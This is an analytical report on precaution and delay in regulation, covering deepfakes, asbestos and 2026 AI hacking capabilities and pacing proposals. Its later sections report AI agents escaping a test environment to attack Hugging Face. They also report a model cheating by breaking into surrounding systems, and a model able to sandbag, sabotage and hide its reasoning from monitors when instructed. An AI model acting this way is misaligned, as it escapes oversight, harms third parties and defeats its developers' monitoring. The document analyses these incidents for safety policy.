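| The measure reduced one risk but could create another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were the swine flu campaign, the saccharin label, the delay in approving food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The journal article behind the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, reached the same conclusion.

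Hansen and Tickner's work is good evidence that critics often make the charge carelessly. Some of the supposed overreactions on the list concerned acid rain, the ozone layer, and second-hand smoke and lung cancer, all of which were real dangers. But 4 out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner started from complaints, most of which came from a few books. A needless rule whose cost nobody noticed would not be on the list, and few people write books about precautions that worked. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to list precautions when regulators adopt them and then follow every one. Mazur came closer to this in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), which follows 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, though not all of them led to rules.

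The definition also makes false alarms hard to find, because proving that something is harmless can take decades. At the time of the review, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. If all 32 disputed cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had acted in each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36. The definition also leaves out rules that were far too strict for a real but small risk, and alarms that changed people's behaviour without any regulation. For example, many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because of a false link to autism, although health agencies kept recommending it.

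Where the review was published may have influenced these choices. It is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which is mostly about missed warnings such as leaded petrol and mercury poisoning in Japan. Hansen and Tickner acknowledged that other researchers might sort the cases differently and published the full list so others could check it.

### Sunstein's objection

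In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later oversaw federal regulation under President Barack Obama, argued that a strong precautionary principle is impossible to follow. Such a principle would require action against any possible serious harm, but acting and not acting both carry risks, so it would forbid every option, including doing nothing. This criticism does not depend on how common false alarms are. Strict drug testing, for example, protects patients from dangerous drugs, but some patients die waiting for effective ones. Giving up nuclear power removes the risk of a reactor accident but may mean burning more coal.

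Sunstein argued that people who think the precautionary principle gives them an answer are looking at only some of the risks. They notice dangers that are vivid or recent, and they feel a loss more strongly than a gain they never received. They may also react to how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. This explains why a regulator may fear approving a harmful product more than delaying a useful one, even when the delay kills more people. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, has published a similar argument that regulators' precautions "cost real lives due to forgone benefits".

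The objection applies to AI safeguards against biological weapons. The same knowledge helps people make vaccines and pathogens, so a filter that slows vaccine research could lead to more deaths in the next pandemic. A developer that counts only the attacks it might prevent will set its filters too strictly.

Sunstein accepted the weaker idea that people need not wait for certainty before taking precautions. He also supported special caution against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that people count the risks the precautions create. Biological weapons are close to the kind of case he had in mind, so his argument supports measuring what the safeguards block more than it supports removing them.

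A better-designed rule can sometimes make the trade-off much smaller. In the 1970s, American scientists found that nitrites, which prevent deadly botulism in bacon and other cured meat, can also form chemicals that cause cancer. Banning nitrites would have reduced the cancer risk but increased the risk of botulism. Regulators instead told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of the start of a new monitoring programme, nearly all bacon had no measurable amount of the cancer-causing chemicals and was still protected against botulism.

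## The cost of delay

Delay does the most damage when a harm grows quickly or cannot be undone. Both were true of sexual deepfakes, images or videos in which AI makes a real person appear naked or sexualised without their consent. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) dates the problem to December 2017, when Reddit users made dozens of fake nude pictures of famous women. American law did not require websites to remove such images on request until May 2026.

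### Four stages of a response

The response lag is the time between the start of a harm and the day a measure against it takes effect. Somebody has to notice the harm, confirm that it is real and serious, decide what to do and put the measure in place. These stages took roughly this long for the American removal rule.

| Stage | What completed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Journalists uncovered the Reddit forum in December 2017 | Weeks |
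| Confirming | A security company published a count of deepfake videos in October 2019 | 22 months |
| Deciding | The president signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025 | 5 years 7 months |
| Putting in place | Platforms' duties began in May 2026 | 12 months |

On these dates, deciding took about two-thirds of the time. The boundaries are debatable, since Reddit had seen enough to ban the forum by February 2018, and by 2023 all but two American states had some law against intimate image abuse. According to the law firm McNees, the act's criminal provisions applied at once, while platforms had a year to prepare. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, now enforces the platforms' duty to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC, 2026).

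In Britain, part of the delay came after Parliament had passed a law against creating sexual deepfakes of adults. The law received royal assent on 19 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Content moderation regulation in Data (Use and Access) Bill*, but it could not take effect until a minister signed regulations. Levitt, a minister, told Parliament in *Intimate Image Abuse* (2026) that such gaps give the criminal justice system time to prepare. After a public outcry, another minister signed the regulations on 15 January 2026, and the offence took effect three weeks later, on 6 February, seven and a half months after royal assent.

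Organisations that control a product can move faster. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT about five weeks after its release, and the social network X restricted its image generator within weeks of an outcry.

### How growth multiplies the cost

Suppose a harm starts at 100 cases a month and doubles every two months. During a twelve-month lag it doubles six times, which is a 64-fold increase. If r is the starting number of cases a month, d the doubling time and T the lag, the total number of cases during the lag is:

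r × (d ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/d) − 1)

Growth rarely continues at that pace, because offenders run out of new users or targets. So the table also shows a harm that starts growing at nearly the same rate but levels off at 1,000 cases a month.

| Response lag | Cases a month by the end, no limit | Total cases, no limit | Cases a month by the end, with limit | Total cases, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
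| 3 months | 283 | 530 | 239 | 480 |
| 6 months | 800 | 2,020 | 471 | 1,530 |
| 12 months | 6,400 | 18,200 | 877 | 5,740 |

If the measure stops the harm completely, halving the lag from twelve months to six prevents 89% of these cases when the harm grows without limit, 73% when its growth levels off, and 50% when it isn't growing. With unlimited growth, even cutting the lag from twelve months to eleven prevents 30%.

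Saving a month has the same benefit at any stage. Drafting regulations or building a filter in advance is often a better way to save time than shortening the confirmation stage, because it does not require acting on weaker evidence.

Measured growth rates vary widely. Fortune (2019) reported that the number of deepfake videos online had almost doubled in seven months, to 14,678. BBC's *Deepfake videos 'double in nine months'* (2019) gave the earlier count as 7,964. These figures imply a doubling time of about eight months if the interval was seven months, or ten if it was nine. At eight months, the harm would grow 2.8-fold during a twelve-month lag, far less than 64-fold.

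The rate can also depend on what people count. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026), a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Yet *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), from the same charity, reported an increase of only 14% in images and videos combined. If both counts used the same method, the number of images fell by about a third, so offenders switching format may explain part of the rise in videos. Both figures cover only what the charity's analysts found.

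### Sexual deepfakes from Reddit to Grok

The timeline below sets the spread of sexual deepfakes beside the responses.

| Date | Warnings and growth | Laws and platform measures |
|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Reddit users make fake nude pictures of famous women | None specific to deepfakes |
| February 2018 | The Reddit forum has more than 90,000 subscribers | Reddit bans it; a replacement site, MrDeepfakes, opens a week later |
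| 2019 | 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic | Some state laws on intimate images |
| December 2024 | More than 34,000 downloadable models for depicting real people | State laws, but no federal ban |
| May 2025 | Press warning about the chatbot Grok | Take It Down Act signed; MrDeepfakes closes |
| June 2025 | Downloadable tools and "nudifier" apps already widespread | Britain passes its law on creating deepfakes |
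| December 2025 to January 2026 | Grok makes about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days | X limits the feature on 9 January and again on 14 January |
| February to March 2026 | About 3% of sampled Grok image conversations still produce such images | British creation offence takes effect |
| April to May 2026 | Activity continues on other sites | Britain passes further offences; US removal duty begins |
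| December 2026 | Not yet measured | European Union ban takes effect |

The security company Deeptrace, which made the 2019 count, reported in *The State of Deepfakes* that the four largest dedicated websites had already received 134 million video views. The first tools required technical skill, but by the 2020s, as Ding and colleagues describe, nudifier apps could "undress" a person from one uploaded photograph within minutes, and selling this service had become a multi-million-dollar business.

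Grok then made the abuse even easier. In December 2025 its developer, xAI, added image editing to the version built into X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to alter her clothes, and the result appeared in the same public thread. One public request now combined four separate steps. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that an abuser previously had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image privately and publish it somewhere else.

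The New York Times (2026) counted 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The estimates differ in period, method and whom they include, but both work out to at least 200,000 sexualised images a day.

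Several governments responded during 2026. A British act passed in April creates offences aimed at the image generators themselves and a duty to remove such material within 48 hours, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). In the European Union, providers may no longer sell AI systems without adequate safeguards against making it (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The EU ban took effect on 2 December, less than a year after Grok's new feature appeared.

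### What earlier action could have prevented

X had the best chance to prevent harm on a large scale. Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day, so restricting it five days sooner would have prevented roughly 1.4 million. Safeguards at launch could have prevented many more, and the company had some warning from a May 2025 press report about Grok, which Ding and colleagues cite. X also did not need a precise estimate before acting, since it restricted the feature before the Center for Countering Digital Hate had published one.

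Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations in which Grok made an image between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Between 2.94% and 3.05% produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. This is much lower than the 41% or more that The New York Times had estimated in January, although the two studies used different definitions and samples. The drop suggests that safeguards could have stopped most of the abuse on X. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted in the later sample were private individuals. Engadget reported that the separate Grok app could still digitally undress people after X introduced its restrictions.

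Bringing the British offence into force earlier might have helped a little. If ministers had signed the regulations as soon as the act passed, the offence would have been in force by mid-July 2025, five months before Grok's new feature. Users who asked for these images on X left public evidence. But the law could not reach most users outside Britain, and nobody has measured how many British users it would have deterred.

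Closing individual websites seems to have achieved less. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied what happened after the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act on 28 April 2025 and MrDeepfakes closed a week later. They combined trends in ordinary pornography sections to estimate how the deepfake sections of three other sites would have grown without these events, and compared the estimate with actual growth over the next 23 weeks.

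Activity rose in the main deepfake section of all three sites. One site had 737 more posts a week than expected and another had 103 more. On the message board 4chan, the section where people request deepfakes had about 3,300 more posts a week, and 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for sexual deepfakes. But activity on one site had begun to rise before the vote, perhaps because of British regulation, and the 4chan estimate comes from a comparison with only nine other sections.

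The study is good evidence that a new law and the loss of one large site did not reduce activity elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about enforcement, because platforms' removal duties began a year later and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the sites were removing images. MrDeepfakes closed when a company withdrew an essential service. Service providers could have done this years earlier, when there were fewer tools and fewer places to move to. Earlier action might have slowed the spread but probably would not have stopped it, since MrDeepfakes quickly replaced the Reddit forum.

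### Harm that later action cannot undo

Published model weights are the clearest example of how the effects of delay can be irreversible. X could change Grok for every user at once because the company controlled the servers the model ran on. But publishing a safer version of a downloadable model such as Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, does not replace the copies people already have.

Users can also train their copies further. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a common method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on to depict a particular person. This can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. By the end of 2024, the hosting site Civitai had 34,439 models labelled as depicting celebrities, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Some of the people labelled as celebrities had fewer than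 10,000 Instagram followers. In a closer study of about 2,000 models that depicted real people, 96% targeted women.

In December 2024, users uploaded almost 2,400 more of these models to Civitai, so each month of delay added many that nobody could fully withdraw. Hosting sites can still slow the spread. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, so banning a few people could reduce new uploads, but it would not delete copies people had already downloaded. Preventing this would have required a decision before the original weights came out, and another developer might still have published something similar. In the formula for waiting, each such release lowers the share of the loss that late action can prevent.

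Businesses and habits can in principle be reversed, but this gets harder with time. Nudifier apps depend on advertisers, app stores, search engines and payment companies, all of which may earn money from them. A ban in 2018 would have applied to hobbyists, whereas the European ban has to contend with an industry that has customers and revenue. Eight years after the first forum opened, the British minister Davies-Jones (2026) wrote in *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* that the government had to stamp out the abuse "before it becomes entrenched".

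People also keep what they learn. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes online communities whose members teach one another to make sexual deepfakes. Many members know that the Take It Down Act covers platforms and people who share images, but not those who only teach or promote the methods, so they carry on. Hackers who learn a new technique from a company's model will likely still know it after the company closes their accounts.

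### Asbestos, cholera and hindsight

Missed warnings about older technologies show how long a response can take. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust contained sharp, glass-like particles and had injured workers. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a century later, in 1998. In the first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001, the European Environment Agency estimated that asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain and would cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. Lecture slides from CCCEP (2015), a British climate economics centre, put the cost to society of the European Union's asbestos cancers between 2000 and 2035 at €400 billion.

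Deane's observation justified controlling the dust and studying the workers' health, but not a complete ban. In 1906 a witness told a government inquiry that factories were already taking considerable trouble over dust, so disease was less likely than before. He seems to have had little evidence for this. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* quotes a former chief medical inspector of factories who by 1934 thought that opportunities for prevention had been "badly missed". Asbestos cancers can take decades to appear, so people continued to die from past exposure long after the ban.

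The authorities acted quickly during a cholera outbreak in London in 1854. The doctor John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who had died in one area over six days had drunk from the same pump. He recommended removing its handle on 7 September, and the authorities did so the next day. Most experts rejected his theory that cholera spread through water, and scientists did not identify the bacterium for another 30 years. The outbreak was already declining, so removing the handle probably saved fewer lives than people often suppose. But it was a good decision on the evidence, because a mistake would only have inconvenienced residents.

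Cases like these don't show that early warnings are usually right. The European Environment Agency's first volume covered hazards that had turned out to be real, and many of its contributors had helped to expose them. Its editors looked for false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but found none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner's later review, which started from complaints about overreaction, had the opposite bias. The asbestos case shows how much harm can follow a missed warning, but not how many of the inspectors' other suspicions in 1898 proved unfounded.

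### When waiting is worth the cost

The best argument for waiting is that later measures can be better targeted. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the most serious AI risks would take or how to test for them. Detailed laws could have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers, so Anthropic supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules, and worries that policy is "at least a year out of step" with AI. He is not neutral, because Anthropic would have been subject to the laws he considered premature.

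The history of deepfakes gives his argument some support. In 2019 much of the public concern was about fake videos of politicians, but 96% of the deepfake videos Deeptrace found were pornographic. A law against election deepfakes would have missed most of the harm. British law addressed the harm better as the problem became clearer, covering first the sharing of images, then their creation and finally the tools used to make them.

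Fast growth in a harm can strengthen the case for waiting for a better measure. Suppose policymakers can adopt only one of two measures. The first would prevent 40% of the harm starting today, and the second would prevent 60% starting in six months. If the harm is steady, the second measure prevents 45% of the total over two years, so it is worth waiting for. If the harm doubles every two months throughout, the second measure prevents almost 60%, because nearly all of the harm comes after the first six months.

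The result changes if early action slows the growth. A measure that immediately lengthened the doubling time from two months to four would prevent 97% of the harm over two years. Early action also prevents more harm when most of the harm comes at the start, as with Grok. And if policymakers can adopt the weaker measure now and replace it later, they prevent 55% of a steady harm, more than either measure would prevent alone. The prospect of a better-targeted measure is a strong reason to wait mainly when the first measure would be expensive or hard to replace.

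A second reason for waiting is that some alarming figures turn out to be wrong. In July 2025 the press reported that an American child protection charity, NCMEC, had received 485,000 AI-related reports of child sexual abuse material in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had been checking its AI training data against a database of known abuse images. Amazon later said that none of its reports involved AI-generated material. By then the misunderstanding had lasted six months and appeared in a press release for a Senate bill.

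The problem was still real. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) lists more than 7,000 reports in 2025 of users making or possessing AI-generated abuse material, and more than 145,000 reports of users altering existing abuse files with AI. But checking should have taken only days, because Amazon could have cleared up the main confusion with a short explanation.

Whether a check is worth the delay depends on how long it takes compared with how long the harm takes to double. If a harm doubles every eight months, a month of checking lets the monthly harm grow by 9%. If it doubles every two months, it grows by 41%. Taking a month to avoid a badly mistaken law is usually reasonable in the first case and may be in the second. With Grok, a month's delay would have allowed millions more images, while a temporary restriction was easy to reverse if the reports proved wrong.

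Defences may also improve while people wait. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, for example, became cheaper and refused fewer requests. But successful attempts become less common only if defences improve faster than attempts increase. Suppose the share of attempts that succeed halves every six months. If attempts double every eight months, successful ones fall by about 30% over a year. If attempts double every two months, successful ones rise 16-fold. Somebody also has to install the better defences. xAI can do this for Grok, but nobody can do it for the copies of Stable Diffusion already on people's computers.

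## Slowing AI training after the 2026 jump in hacking ability

In 2026, two AI companies held back their own models because they had become very good at hacking. Anthropic restricted access to a finished model in April, based on test results alone. OpenAI halted some of its training in the summer, after models it was testing broke into another company's systems. By the end of the year, senior people at both companies were proposing limits on how fast anyone should make AI more capable.

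### Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. In the previous few weeks the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times. The model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

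Evidence of hacking ability is unusually easy to check, because the people who maintain the software can test whether a reported flaw lets someone crash the machine. Anthropic therefore had firm evidence of what the model could do, but it had to guess how much harm would follow if anyone could use the model.

Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. It also committed up to $100 million in free use of the model. Shelving the model would have left those flaws in place, and Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, perhaps without safeguards. It wanted defenders to repair as much as possible first.

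This head start helped only as far as defenders could finish repairs. By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. The company was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and it knew of no developer with safeguards good enough for a general release.

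Yet by 12 June customers were already using Anthropic's Fable 5, which GovConWire describes as the general-purpose version of the Mythos model. The Fable models have safeguards that block or limit risky work. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the safeguards had improved very quickly or Anthropic had settled for less than it first intended. The company still reserves the full hacking abilities for organisations it has vetted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

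### OpenAI halts some training

In July, roughly 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face over six days, according to a METR investigation described in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

In response, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet, then restarted them one by one under stricter controls. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A model learns much of its coding skill in this stage of training, by practising tasks and receiving rewards for good results.

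A second warning came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced that Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in, had done so well in recent tests that the company "cannot rule out" a Critical level of hacking ability. A model reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. It also reaches it if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

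The company's restrictions overlapped, and they ended at different times.

| Measure | What it covered | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Astra | Internal work that did not meet new security standards | Job by job, as each met the standards |
| Halt in reinforcement learning | The latest models meant for release | After two weeks |
| Hold on the largest planned run | Future versions of Astra | 28 August |
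| Hold on some smaller experiments | Experimental training | Still in place on 1 September |

OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing while its largest run was on hold (Fortune, 2026). Even so, this may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

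Within 25 days, fuller testing settled whether Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, that it did. Astra had a perfect score on a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because it might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones, and Astra again did far better than Sol. It also used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate exercise run by experts, it broke through the defences of a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system.

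The concern about Astra's abilities that led to the August precaution was therefore correct. It was never as clear whether the concern behind the 2025 biological safeguards was correct. A developer can test a real exploit on its own machines in a few hours, but nobody can safely test a real biological weapon.

### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Organisations in its Daybreak Access programme got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities, though OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later. The company warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

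The safeguards were clearly better than before. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and Sol 59%. But an attacker can keep trying. If ten attempts were independent, there would be a 59% chance that Astra complied with at least one. Other defences, such as classifiers and limits on suspicious accounts, would then have to stop the attacker.

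OpenAI also tested whether the models would misbehave without an attacker. It gave them extremely hard hacking problems and planted a way to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did.

That result is less reassuring because Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Although Astra was following instructions in these cases and broke security rules less often than Sol overall, good behaviour in tests is weaker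 evidence when a model is better at hiding bad behaviour.

### Whether this was early action

OpenAI acted late on the risk that its own models would attack someone, and the two-week halt came only after the break-in. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal team had noticed agents communicating in forbidden ways and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signs should have prompted a faster response.

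OpenAI already monitored many of its main training runs, but it had not switched the monitors on for the tests that led to the break-in. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Getting that warning would have required someone with the authority to connect the reports and extend the monitoring, but no further research into the danger.

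OpenAI did act early on the risk of criminals using Astra. It announced its concern before anyone outside the company had the model, and it strengthened the safeguards before release. It is less clear that it would have done as much without the break-in. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But the company had been running its internal tests with weaker safeguards than its public products had, and it changed this only after July.

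OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and Amodei also treated it as a warning of something worse. The economic damage was minimal, so acting afterwards could still count as early relative to a much larger incident. But waiting for a warning like this would be a poor general policy, because a developer can't ensure that its first serious accident will be small.

### What the delay cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for either. Astra came out 27 days after the announcement that it might be Critical, which gives some idea of the scale, though some of that time would have gone to ordinary release preparation.

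The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, so a team with a fixed number of chips could do about 17% less of that work. When the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false positive. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity, so false alarms will interrupt some harmless research.

Defenders bore some of the burden, since they had to wait for a model that could have helped them find flaws. OpenAI seems to have kept its competitive position. When it released Astra, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

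A rough calculation suggests the precaution was worthwhile even if it was expensive. Suppose the delay and new safeguards cost $1 billion and would prevent half of a $200 billion loss from a runaway or stolen hacking model. By the cost-loss rule, they are worth it if the probability of that loss is above 1%. The $1 billion is a guess, but even at $5 billion the threshold would be only 5%. The $200 billion figure is more doubtful, and it comes from Amodei's argument for slowing down.

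### Amodei's argument for slower progress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He was worried by the recent acceleration in AI progress and by the Hugging Face incident. He argued that a more capable group of agents, equally willing to misbehave, could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

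The forecast is a personal judgment by the head of a company, and he gave no calculation for it. But it matters even if it isn't very likely to come true. The work he wants to do first, making AI systems reliably follow their developers' intentions, would take longer than 6 to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei was not proposing to stop training. Under his plan, developers would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The plan has three steps:

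1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its own staff.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately.

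### The 2023 pause letter in hindsight

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, had already published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. He compares it to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behaviour, which makes them worth studying.

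This argument is about what people can learn from delay, and it is fairly convincing on technical research. The failures behind the Hugging Face incident involved long tasks and cooperation among hundreds of agents. Researchers with only GPT-4 could have speculated about such failures but could hardly have observed them.

The argument is weaker for institutions. The letter called for developers to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, and for governments to build up regulators. Neither task required a model that could hack. A system for giving outside evaluators access to AI companies would have taken time to negotiate in 2023, as it did in 2026, but it would have been ready before the summer's incident. But detailed protocols written in 2023 might have covered the wrong dangers, as Amodei has said of early AI laws.

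Waiting until a pause would be useful also makes it harder to achieve, because by the time models are dangerous enough to learn from, they are valuable enough that companies are reluctant to slow down. If Amodei is right about 2023, the useful period for a slowdown begins late and may be short.

### Five principles for a law

In November Amodei outlined a possible American law in the second part of his essay. Amodei named five principles:

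- requirements to assess risks
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of improving AI
- pacing the frontier of AI

The first three would mostly let outsiders see what companies are doing. The last two would limit how fast they could do it and would be much harder to design. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and people would lose its benefits.

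### Choosing a measure of progress

A limit on the pace of AI needs a measure that companies can't easily get round. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using "pretraining loss", among other measures. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

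loss = average of −ln(p)

Perplexity, a related figure, is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If training raises that probability to 1 in 4, the perplexity falls to 4 and the loss from about 2.1 to 1.4.

Pachocki proposed that developers each adopt a series of "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross the next limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a given milestone. Safeguards would therefore have to be in place before the AI gained a new ability, whereas usually the new ability triggers them.

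Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

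Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI halted in the summer, so a developer could comply with a limit on loss and still use reinforcement learning to produce a model that is much better at hacking. Companies' loss figures are also hard to compare unless the companies test their models on the same text and split it into words or word fragments in the same way.

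A limit on computing power would have problems too. Kaplan wrote that recent gains in ability have come more from better methods than from extra computing power, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's AI law uses that figure to identify the most advanced AI, so most of these models fell below its threshold. Anthropic kept at least one of the 2026 models from the public because it was so good at hacking, but that model could have been either above or below the threshold.

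Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three other measures in September: how much AI research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first is closest to what Amodei's speed limits would restrict. All three depend on internal records, so they are useful for a limit only if someone independent can inspect those records.

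### The effect of rivals

Nicholas Decker, who writes about economics, has argued against slowing down, saying that rivals would catch up and that the danger is distant.

If the leading AI developer slows down alone, it can delay the frontier by at most the length of its lead, unless its decision changes what rivals do. Suppose it is three months ahead and halves its pace, while its closest rival carries on as before. The rival catches up after six months, and the best model in the world is then three months behind where it would have been. From then on, the frontier advances at the rival's pace. If the leader stops completely, the rival catches up after three months, and the delay is again three months.

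Anthropic's lead in hacking ability lasted only four or five months. It announced Mythos Preview in April, and by early August OpenAI had a model that it thought might be Critical. That lead is much shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, so his plan depends on the steps that need agreement. The same timing supports short unilateral delays, such as OpenAI's, when a developer has a specific safeguard to install.

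A company's decision can also influence its rivals. Amodei argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, other companies often follow because recruits and customers ask about it. Two events in 2026 give this some support. OpenAI's phased release of Astra resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos, and Anthropic published its loss curve in response to OpenAI's.

But a restricted release is easy to copy because it can make money. Vetted defenders are the customers for defensive security, and OpenAI regards those sales as a critical source of revenue (Fortune, 2026). A halt in training brings in no revenue, so Anthropic's example is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long slowdown.

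A distant danger is a reason to wait only if it is further away than the time needed to prepare. The Hugging Face case shows that models already attack systems without being instructed to, but not that a catastrophe is near. Someone who thinks the worst dangers are ten years away could reasonably wait, especially since Amodei's own view of 2023 implies that a slowdown can come too early to be useful. But someone who gives his 6-to-12-month estimate a 10% chance has much less reason to wait, because if that estimate is right, two years of safety research would finish too late.

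### Companies that police themselves

Dave Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, has challenged the idea of AI companies policing themselves. Critics can point to several examples from 2026. OpenAI decided what its own tests meant, when it was safe to resume training and when to release Astra. Anthropic's chief executive proposed rules that his own company would operate under.

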